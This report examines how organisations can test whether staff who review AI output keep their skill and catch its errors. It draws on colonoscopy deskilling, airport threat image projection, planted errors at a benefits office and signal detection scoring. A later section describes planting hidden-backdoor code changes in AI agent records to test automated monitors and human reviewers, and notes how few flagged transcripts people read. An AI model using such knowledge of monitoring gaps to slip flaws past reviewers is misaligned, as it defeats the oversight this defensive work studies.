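The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the doctors didn't choose when to use it.

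The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done on days when the AI was off in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

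This is serious evidence, because it concerns real patients and a measure linked to preventing cancer. But a before-and-after design can't rule out that something else that changed over the same months caused the fall in the detection rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, lists general trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible causes. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. The detection rate still fell after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

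The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. The invented figures below show how much such a group could matter. In each row, results at the centres with AI fall by 6 points, as they did in Poland.

| Invented centres without AI, same months | Their change | Change left for AI to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 28% to 28% | 0 points | −6 points |
| 28% to 23% | −5 points | −1 point |
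| 28% to 31% | +3 points | −9 points |

In the middle row, the change came mostly from something other than AI that affected every centre. In the last row, the Polish figures would understate the harm. A comparison group also adds random error. If it had as many patients as the Polish study, the margin of error would grow from about 4.5 points to 6.3, and even the 6-point result in the top row would no longer be statistically significant. The comparison group should therefore be the larger of the two groups if possible.

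Another study found no such fall in examinations without AI. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 colonoscopies matched for similar patients. Doctors who already had detection rates of 25% or more improved, while those with lower rates stayed about the same. Some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system, and a single centre may be unusual. The study was also observational, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it lasted three years rather than three months.

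The editorial attributes the fall in the Polish study especially to less experienced doctors. That describes the 19 participants poorly, since they had 8 to 39 years of experience.

### Training in which ability held or grew

Some people get better at working alone after using AI. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, taught 24 surgical trainees to stitch a wound in a pig's kidney with a robot. During practice, half saw a red line on the screen showing where an expert would move the instrument next. Each trainee made ten attempts over seven days. Attempts 1, 5 and 10 were the tests, and nobody had guidance on them.

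The groups started at the same level. On the last attempt, the trainees who had practised with guidance did better on six of eight measures. They took 310 seconds on average, compared with 383 for the others, and the largest gap left in the wound was 3.5 mm, compared with 5.3 mm. The experts who scored the videos didn't know who had received guidance. The design has most of what the benefits office needs: a baseline, a comparison group, wounds cut to a standard size and regular attempts without help.

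The study included only 24 people over one week and did not check later whether the skill lasted. The guided group made fewer errors, but the difference was not significant. The participants were beginners with little skill to lose, so the study shows that AI can help people learn to work without it, but not that experienced surgeons would keep their skills.

In schools, the effect has depended on what the AI does. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. The trial covered four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another with a version that used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a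 third with only textbooks and notes.

The ordinary tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but those students then scored 17% lower than the textbook group on an exam without AI. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its students did about as well as the textbook group on the exam, with no statistically detectable deficit. Fan cautions that this suggests, but doesn't establish, that better design can prevent the harm. Even the guided tutor's large gain in practice produced no clear gain on the exam. Judged by practice scores alone, both tutors would have looked very successful.

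Shen and Tamkin's main study suggests something similar for adults. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower (d = 0.74). The paper reports this gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster on the tasks.

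The largest gap was on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. People overseeing an AI need debugging skills to catch its mistakes in code.

The researchers also used screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they had worked. Four people who only had the AI write code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach.

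Fan thinks a strong candidate explanation is that AI is harmless as long as people do the thinking themselves, but she points out that no study in her review randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did. Researchers have instead assigned people to different tools, and people can use a hint-giving tool lazily or an answer-giving tool carefully.

In some trials, access to AI raised scores. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students in which an AI tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read by themselves first. An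 office has to test its own staff to find out whether its AI is harmful, because it can't infer this from whether the AI gives answers or hints.

### How many claims and reviewers

Suppose the benefits office puts together 40 test claims that are harder than its usual work, and a reviewer would get 80% of such claims right in the long run. Her score on any 40 will vary by chance, and the standard error measures how much. For accuracy p on n claims, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/40), or about 6 percentage points.

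To find out whether she has got worse, the office subtracts one session's score from another's. Luck affects both scores, so the standard error of the change is about 9 points. A 6-point fall is two or three claims out of 40, and she could easily drop that much without having lost any skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point fall in one reviewer with the usual 5% significance test, the office would need about 770 claims per session, which would take her nearly two months at 24 minutes each.

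A change across the whole team is much easier to measure. If all 40 reviewers do 40 claims per session, the office has 1,600 decisions each time, and the standard error of the change in the average falls to about 1.5 points. A 6-point fall would be four times that and hard to miss. Each session would take each reviewer two working days.

Adding a comparison group makes the test fairer but less precise. With 20 reviewers using the AI and 20 still waiting for it, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' changes is about 3 points, so the office would detect a true 6-point effect only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 80 claims per reviewer in each session, or about 2,560 hours of work across both sessions.

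These figures assume that everyone's skill changes by about the same amount, but a few reviewers may lose a lot while others lose nothing. The office should therefore calculate each reviewer's change and use the spread of those changes to work out the standard error. It should also retest any reviewer whose score fell a long way, because one bad session may be bad luck.

The same uncertainty affects the pass mark for the 15 outage reviewers. On a test of 40 ordinary urgent claims, a reviewer whose true accuracy is 88% will score below 85% about one time in five. The office would do better to give reviewers who score near the pass mark another set of claims than to drop them from the list after one attempt.

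Small pilot studies often exaggerate effects, so they are a risky guide to how many people a full test needs. Shen and Tamkin found an effect of d = 1.7 in a pilot with 20 people, planned their main study to detect an effect half that size, and then found 0.74. An effect half as large takes about four times as many people to detect, so an office that relies on its pilot's estimate may run a full test that is far too small.

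### Withholding an AI that helps

Testing people without AI on real cases deprives someone of the AI's help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, for every 100 patients examined without AI, about eight would leave with no adenoma found although a doctor using AI would have found one. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial in which doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. Neither figure measures how many lives the AI saves, but a hospital can't assume that switching it off is harmless.

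The Polish researchers argued that their AI-off days were ethical because colonoscopy with and without AI were both part of routine care. That was reasonable in 2021, when the software was new to these centres. The argument weakens as AI becomes standard, and a hospital that wants to test its doctors in five years may not be able to use it. In favour of testing, Budzyń and colleagues suggest extending the principle of "do no harm" to doctors' own capability. Future patients will need doctors who can cope when the AI fails, and without tests nobody will know whether their doctors can.

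Suppose all 40 reviewers at the benefits office each decided 40 live claims without the AI. With their accuracy at 88% and the AI's at 95%, they would make about 112 more wrong decisions than if they had accepted all its recommendations. Some of those decisions would leave people without money they were entitled to, which is hard to justify when the office can get most of the same information another way.

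An alternative is to test reviewers on past claims, which puts no claimant at risk and lets every reviewer work on the same material. But the office can't use the original decisions as the answer key, because reviewers may have copied them from the AI. Two experienced caseworkers should decide each test claim again without seeing the AI's recommendation, and settle any disagreement between them. Both they and the reviewers taking the test should apply the rules in force at the time of the original decision.

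Testing people on past claims measures their skill better than their effort. People who know they are being tested may try harder than usual, so a good score shows that they can decide claims alone, but not that they would keep making the effort on a normal workday with thirty more claims waiting. Putting the test claims in the normal work queue reduces this problem a little.

Simulation has similar limits. The pig kidneys in Zhou and colleagues' study didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. In colonoscopy, a recorded video could test whether a doctor recognises an adenoma on the screen, but not whether she would have steered the camera to the right place.

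If the office does need live claims, it can protect claimants by leaving out urgent cases and holding every decision until someone has checked it. The reviewer decides without the AI, and the office records her answer for the test. The office then runs the AI, and a second reviewer settles any disagreement before the letter goes out. A test with 1,600 claims would produce about 250 disagreements, which would take roughly 100 hours to resolve. The office could also have reviewers answer first permanently, but whether that preserves their skill is a separate question.

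A clinic can't run the same test with colonoscopies, because the patient would have to go through the procedure again. Instead, a colleague could watch the AI's output on a separate screen and speak up if the doctor moves past a growth the AI has marked. The clinic would count that growth as missed, and the doctor could still go back and remove it.

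## Planting wrong advice to see whether people catch it

A reviewer who can decide claims without the AI may still miss its mistakes once it is turned back on, because she has stopped looking for them. About 50 of the 1,000 recommendations it gives her each month are wrong, but nobody knows which 50 until a claimant appeals or the quality team rechecks the file. The office can find out sooner whether she catches mistakes by planting errors among the real recommendations and counting how many she overrides.

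Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, so most of the evidence on how to do it comes from X-ray screening rather than AI advice.

### Threat image projection

Baggage screeners search X-ray images for guns, knives and bombs, which passengers hardly ever carry. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software added the object. If it did, she examines the X-ray again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The software logs whether she found or missed each planted weapon, and her hit rate is the share she found.

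Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these records from a European airport, covering 1,199,838 planted images and 728 screeners. The airport aimed to plant an image of a weapon in 2.9% of bags. It used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of the images every year. The screeners knew they were being monitored. EU rules require extra training for anyone whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

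### Setting up planted errors at the benefits office

The office first needs a set of wrong recommendations. The best source is the AI's own past mistakes, because invented ones may be easier to spot or of a kind that the AI never makes. Two experienced caseworkers should confirm the right answer for each claim and keep only the claims where something in the file contradicts the recommendation. Otherwise, reviewers could be marked down unfairly for missing a mistake they couldn't have found in the file.

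The office could change the recommendation on a live claim, much as the airport adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. But it is safer to prepare a whole claim, including its file. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) describes the airport equivalent, a ready-made X-ray image of a bag with a weapon in it. Someone can check the image for realism beforehand, but it works only where screeners can't see that the bag in front of them is a different one. The office doesn't have this problem because claims reviewers don't meet the claimant. It can take an old claim, change the names, dates and amounts, and keep the AI's original reason and style.

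Each reviewer would get 20 planted errors among her 1,000 claims a month (2%), at random times during her shifts. The 40 reviewers would spend about 128 hours a month in total on these claims, enough time to review 800 real ones. A few more prepared claims should carry correct recommendations, so that a reviewer who recognizes a prepared claim can't assume its recommendation is wrong.

After the reviewer presses the button, the system must stop every planted claim before a payment or letter goes out. The office should test this on a dummy batch first. It should also keep planted claims out of its monthly statistics and out of any data that the supplier uses to train the AI.

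For each planted error, the office records the decision, the time taken, the pages the reviewer opened and her reason for any override. These details help to explain a miss. A reviewer who never opened the file didn't check the recommendation. If another reviewer read the payslip on page six and still pressed "refuse", the office has to ask her why. The record can also show that a reviewer did the wrong kind of check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of producing evidence that could reveal the fault.

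Once the reviewer's decision is final, a message should explain that the office planted the claim and point to the document that contradicted the recommendation. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in planted images may assume a bag is safe once a message shows that nothing in it was planted. If a claims reviewer overrides a real recommendation and sees no message while she can still change her decision, she may likewise conclude that the AI was right.

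The office also has to replace planted errors that have become familiar. A reviewer sees 240 of them a year, so with a library of 240 claims she would see each one about once a year. But reviewers talk to each other, and a claim from a circus performer with three employers is easier to remember than an X-ray of a knife. If the catch rate for one planted claim suddenly rises, the office has good reason to retire it.

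### How many planted errors a score needs

Some planted errors are harder than others, and a reviewer may happen to get a run of easy ones. Reliability measures how much this kind of luck affects comparisons between people. In the standard model, a person's score X is her true score T plus an error e that averages zero, and

reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X.

With a reliability of 0.7, real differences between reviewers account for 70% of the variation in their scores, and luck accounts for the other 30%.

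To estimate reliability, Buser and colleagues randomly split each screener's planted images into two halves and measured how closely the hit rates from the two halves agreed across all screeners. Each half contains fewer images than the whole, so its score is less reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

r₂ = k·r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r₁).

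The formula follows from how variance grows when more answers are added up. With k times as many answers, the real differences between people's totals become k times as large, so the variance due to those differences becomes k² times as large. Good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the variance due to luck becomes only k times as large. This assumes that the extra items are of the same kind and that people's skill stays the same. Those assumptions were doubtful for weapons projected at random into different bags over six months, but when Buser and colleagues measured reliability directly for different numbers of images, the results closely matched the formula.

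About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. At 20 planted errors a month, the benefits office would need five months to reach 100. One month provides a fifth of that number, so k = 0.2 and the reliability is (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), or 0.32. If the office ranked its reviewers every month, about two-thirds of the variation in their scores would be due to luck.

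The airport's figures apply to claims reviewers only if they differ from each other about as much as screeners do. If the average catch rate is 85%, a reliability of 0.7 with 100 errors means that reviewers' true catch rates typically lie 5 or 6 points from the average. The office can check this by splitting its own data in half and correlating the halves, but with 40 reviewers the correlation would be uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction.

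### Scores that lead to retraining

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For a score with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

The table shows why, using the office's pass mark of 80% of errors caught. The last column gives the chance that a reviewer who catches 85% of errors in the long run fails the test through bad luck.

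| Planted errors | Time at 20 a month | Reliability | Chance of failing by bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 month | 0.32 | 17% |
| 100 | 5 months | 0.7 | 7% |
| 171 | 9 months | 0.8 | 3% |
| 386 | 19 months | 0.9 | Under 1% |

If all 40 reviewers were this good, a pass mark applied to one month's planted errors would still send about seven for retraining. Using nine months of planted errors would reduce that to about one. An unnecessary training day does little harm, so nine months of data is adequate for that decision, but it is a weak basis for cutting someone's pay. Waiting 19 months would give a better score, but the reviewer's skill may change in the meantime.

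The airport could collect data much faster, because a bag takes seconds to screen and a claim takes minutes to review. Its average screener saw 345 planted images every six months.

The office can notice a serious problem in less than nine months if it follows up whenever a reviewer catches 12 or fewer of her 20 planted errors in a month. A reviewer whose long-run rate is 50% would trigger a follow-up in 87% of months, and one whose rate is 85% would do so in less than 1%. The follow-up could be a conversation and a separate session with 40 more planted errors, which would show whether she needs training.

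After a month, the office can also measure its reviewers' overall catch rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, because together they respond to 800 planted errors in that time.

### Errors that are too easy

At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the number of planted images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last six. The average hit rate had also risen, which probably caused a ceiling effect. When almost all screeners find almost all the planted images, a test can't distinguish the best screeners from the good ones. Each screener's score had become more precise, but the differences between screeners had shrunk even faster.

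Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. The benefits office should do the same, even though a simple pass mark still works when most scores are near the maximum. A reviewer who catches 95% of the planted errors clearly passes, but she may have caught them only because they were easy.

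Planted images can also look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their airport. They judged that 24% contained artefacts, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In all, 34% had at least one of these faults, but the screeners rated only 14% as artificial overall. At least one fault appeared in 65% of the images of trays of loose items, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

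These faults had only a small effect on the miss rate. In their 2025 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 83 other screeners search the same 600 images, with and without the weapons. Weapons lying at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but weapons that seemed to pass through other objects were not. Without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%. Excluding uncluttered images had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 points.

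The office should therefore worry less about slightly odd wording in a planted claim than about a short file with the crucial payslip on page one. It can check for both problems by giving the quality team a mix of planted claims and real AI mistakes. If the team can tell which are which, reviewers probably can too. If the team finds the planted mistakes faster than the real ones, the planted ones are too easy.

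### Do planted errors predict real ones?

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests, a lower rate than for planted images. Buser and colleagues point out that a screener who finds 90% of planted images of weapons won't necessarily find 90% of real weapons.

Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in the 1,184 covert tests. A hit rate on planted images one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, equivalent to finding about 85% of real items instead of 79%. The result comes from a single airport, and it is an association rather than a forecast because the planted images came from both the six months before and the six months after each covert test. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mitroff and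 others that found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

The difficulty of the test affected detection much more than differences between screeners did. The odds of finding an item in the most complex covert tests were about an eighth of the odds in the simplest. A screener who finds an item nine times out of ten in the simplest tests would find it only about half the time in the most complex. A catch rate therefore means little unless the office also reports how hard its planted errors were to catch.

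The quality team's monthly recheck is the benefits office's own version of a covert test. It should find about 25 real errors a month, or 150 over six months, that reviewers could have caught from the file. If reviewers caught 70% of these but 88% of the planted errors, the planted errors are too easy and the office should make them harder. There are too few real errors to check each reviewer's score this way.

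### Planting makes errors more common

People are less likely to find something when it is rare. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, confirmed this in a laboratory study that varied how often prohibited items appeared in X-ray images. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) attribute the effect to people becoming more reluctant to report a threat when they rarely see one. Planting threats can therefore make people more willing to raise an alarm, including a false one, which is another reason to count wrong overrides.

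Airports plant weapons partly to keep screeners alert. This effect complicates measuring alertness, because the test itself changes how alert people are.

At the benefits office, planting 20 errors in 1,000 claims makes a small difference, raising the number of wrong recommendations a reviewer sees from 50 to about 69. But if a better version of the AI were wrong on only 5 claims in 1,000, planting would take her from about one error every four working days to more than one a day, and four out of five of those errors would be planted. A catch rate of 85% under those conditions doesn't show how often she would catch errors if the planting stopped.

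An office that relies on its reviewers to catch errors should therefore keep planting errors indefinitely, as airports do. For a one-off audit, it can use each reviewer's first three planted errors, before people have much chance to adapt. That gives 120 responses, enough to measure the office's overall catch rate to within about 7 points.

Permanent planting brings back Bainbridge's worry about operators losing trust in the computer. The message after each planted error partly addresses this, because reviewers can exclude the planted errors when they judge the AI. The office can also publish the AI's real error rate every month. Still, the exercise is meant to make reviewers somewhat more suspicious. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI builds and tests, recommends planted faults because they exercise reviewers' vigilance. It cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding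 that experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right and recovered when its reliability varied.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

Planted errors may be even more useful where people approve actions that an AI agent proposes, because approval records are hard to interpret on their own. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least 5 percentage points, 65% moved towards approving more. That could mean the agents had improved or the reviewers had stopped checking. The effort reviewers put into comments suggested habit more than better agents, but a planted error is a more direct test because the tester knows it should be rejected.

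*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for banks, called habituation testing. The bank occasionally inserts a proposed action with an error that matters, such as a loan application with the wrong income. If the reviewer approves it, the system blocks the action before it has any effect. The planted action should also be benign, a sensible precaution in case the block fails.

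Hsu and colleagues would use the result to classify the system as well as to assess its reviewers. In one of their autonomy tiers, a person must approve every important action the agent takes. The next tier up covers agents that handle the whole task and ask for help when uncertain. If people approve reflexively, Hsu and colleagues would place the agent in the higher tier, even if its settings require approval. They would consider catch rates, approval times, and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals.

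This is a good use of planted errors because it treats careless approval as a property of the whole arrangement. But the proposal is a working draft with no results. Hsu and colleagues have not set the pass marks, and they list as a research question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

An agent's action is also harder to fake than an X-ray image, because a proposal to close a bank account, for example, has to fit the agent's earlier steps and the records that the reviewer can look up. The bank could show the reviewer a replay of a real past case, up to the point where the agent went wrong.

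### Has anyone tested people who review AI?

No organisation appears to have published results from planting errors among the AI recommendations or actions that its own staff review. The gap is most striking at the companies building the most advanced AI, where agents now do much of the research work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that their employer, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has planted failures in the records of AI agents' work to test whether automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI catch them. They write that nobody has run, or at least publicly shared, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

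They propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' activity and measuring the share that both the monitors and the people miss. They point out that other fields already accept such tests. Besides airport screening, they cite American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside patients' samples or face sanctions.

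Their measure would show how well the whole system works, but very little about the human reviewers. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50, so hardly any of the planted flaws would reach a person. To test the reviewers, the company would also have to place flaws directly among the transcripts people read. At a rate of 2%, the whole team would see one a week and take almost two years to reach 100. Where people review so little, separate test sessions would be quicker.

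### What to tell the staff

Planting errors involves some deception, since a reviewer spends ten minutes on a claimant who doesn't exist. The office can limit this by telling everyone beforehand that it plants errors, roughly how many, and who sees the scores. It then keeps secret only which claims are planted.

Telling staff about the test may raise the scores. Pistillo and colleagues think planted-flaw tests plausibly overstate how much people detect in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. This is a serious problem for a one-week audit, but it matters less when planting is permanent, because a reviewer who thinks any claim might be a test has a reason to check the real ones too. Secrecy might give a more accurate first result, but staff would find out as soon as the first message appeared, and the office would have to explain why it hadn't told them.

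The *Human review* page from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a more deceptive test, "mystery shopping", as an option for organisations. When reviewers disagree with the AI, the organisation gives them deliberately misleading information. The page doesn't set out a procedure. At the benefits office, a reviewer might override a refusal and then see a false notice that a second check had confirmed the refusal. This would test whether she stands by her judgement under pressure, which an ordinary planted error doesn't. But it could also teach her to distrust genuine corrections, so the office should use it rarely and explain it straight afterwards.

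Hsu and colleagues say that habituation testing needs labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse, but they don't say which. The benefits office could agree the rules with staff representatives before it plants any errors. For example, team leaders might see only team totals, while individual scores go to the reviewer and a trainer. Nobody would have to retrain because of a score based on fewer than 171 planted errors unless a follow-up session confirmed the problem.

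## Scoring overrides

After a few months of testing, the benefits office has thousands of decisions to turn into scores. The easiest score to calculate is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers overrode, but people interpret it in opposite ways. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Most people take such figures to mean that the alerts are failing, but *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI that recommends homes to buyers, treats "meaningful overrides" as a sign of a healthy product.

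*Learning from Disagreement* favours a third interpretation, that each override is valuable training data because an expert considered the recommendation and preferred something else. Whether any of these interpretations is correct depends on how many overrides were right, which the override rate doesn't measure.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each decide 1,000 claims from self-employed people. The AI is less accurate on these claims than on most, and 100 of its recommendations are wrong. Ana and Ben each override 100 recommendations.

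| AI's recommendation | Reviewer's response | Final decision | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Overrides it | Correct (an appropriate override) | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Incorrect | 20 | 90 |
| Right | Overrides it | Incorrect | 20 | 90 |
| Right | Accepts it | Correct | 880 | 810 |
| **Correct decisions** | | | **960 (96%)** | **820 (82%)** |

The AI alone would have got 90% of the claims right. Ana's overrides raise that by 6 percentage points, while Ben's lower it by 8. Ben would have done equally well by overriding 100 claims at random. If the supplier used the overrides as training data, 20 of Ana's and 90 of Ben's would train the AI on wrong answers.

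*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calculates the range of final accuracy possible at a given override rate. Each correct override adds one correct decision and each wrong override removes one, so a reviewer improves on the AI only if more than half of her overrides are correct. When the AI is 90% accurate and the reviewer overrides 10% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

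An extreme override rate is still informative. A reviewer who never overrides the AI is as accurate as the AI. One who overrides it on more than 200 of these 1,000 claims must be less accurate, because even if she catches all 100 errors, she also overrides more than 100 correct recommendations. In general, nobody can be more accurate than the AI while overriding it at more than twice its error rate. The office can check for this if it knows roughly how many recommendations were wrong, even if it doesn't know which ones.

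Overall accuracy isn't enough either, because it combines responses to right and wrong recommendations and can hide whether people catch the wrong ones. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of cases in which people responded appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations didn't measurably help people catch errors. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant.

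### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily she reports one of them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to study how people detect an AI's errors.

In this theory, each claim gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the recommendation is wrong. Wrong recommendations produce more evidence on average, but the amounts overlap because a right recommendation can look odder than a wrong one. The reviewer overrides when the evidence exceeds a threshold, which she may have set without realising it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for wrong recommendations and the average for right ones. The decision criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those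 averages. Both are measured in standard deviations.

To calculate them, the office needs the hit rate H, which is the share of wrong recommendations she overrode, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of right ones she overrode. The function Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is 0.84 and Z(0.1) is −1.28. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

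The formulas assume that both kinds of evidence follow bell curves with the same spread, one centred d′/2 above the midpoint and the other d′/2 below it. Then Z(H) = d′/2 − c and Z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80/100 = 0.80 | 20/900 = 0.022 | 0.84 + 2.01 = 2.85 | 0.58 |
| Ben | 10/100 = 0.10 | 90/900 = 0.10 | −1.28 + 1.28 = 0 | 1.28 |

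Ben's d′ of 0 means he was no more likely to override the AI when it was wrong than when it was right. Anyone who overrides at random gets 0, however often they do it. A positive c means a reviewer is reluctant to override, and a negative c means the reviewer overrides readily.

Some reluctance to override is sensible when most recommendations are right. If Ana lowered her criterion to 0 without reading files any better, she would catch 92 wrong recommendations instead of 80, but she would also override about 69 right ones instead of 20, and her accuracy would fall from 96% to 92%. Accuracy is highest when the criterion equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong recommendations, divided by d′. For Ana that is ln(9)/2.85, or 0.77, which is slightly stricter than her own. If missing a wrong recommendation did nine times as much harm as overriding a right one, the best criterion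 would be 0. The office should decide how bad each mistake is before it tells anyone to be more critical of the AI.

A low d′ and a high c also need different remedies. A reviewer with a low d′ may need training, or the file may not contain what she needs to spot the error. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, list the ability to detect the relevant cues as a precondition for success. A reviewer with a high d′ and a high c can recognise errors but lets many of them through, perhaps because each override needs a team leader's signature. Dropping that requirement might lower her c, but it wouldn't improve her d′.

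Inattention affects both d′ and c. Suppose Ana opened only half the files and accepted the recommendations on the rest. She would then override 40 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, which would lower her d′ to 2.0 and raise her c to 1.3, even though she reads a file as well as before. The office can distinguish inattention from a loss of skill only by checking which files she opened.

Small counts also cause problems for d′. A reviewer who catches all 20 of her planted errors in a month has a hit rate of 1, and Z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, which makes her hit rate 20.5/21. But d′ is still unreliable when it is based on so few answers, and most reviewers would find it hard to understand. The office should keep its pass marks as plain rates and use d′ and c to work out why someone failed. Ana would fail the limit of 1 wrong override per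 100 correct recommendations. The office set that limit for ordinary claims, where the AI is wrong half as often.

### How the interface moves the criterion

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used d′ and c to compare five interface designs. They analysed results from 290 people in the UK, who each solved 20 puzzles. In each puzzle, people saw 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. The AI's prepared answers were right 70% of the time.

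In this experiment, a hit meant spotting a theme that was present, not catching a mistake by the AI. A lower c means people needed less evidence to say a theme was present.

| Design | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | – |
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
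| Tools for exploring the evidence, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the designs. All three designs with a recommendation lowered the criterion, so people made a different mix of mistakes. The equivalent at the benefits office would be an interface that led to more wrong refusals and fewer wrong approvals. Claimants would notice this change, but the office wouldn't if it looked only at accuracy.

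Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but whether it was harmful depends on which mistake is worse. Participants were very reluctant at baseline, with a criterion of 1.16, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in criterion. That is weak evidence about professionals, since the participants were lay people recruited online.

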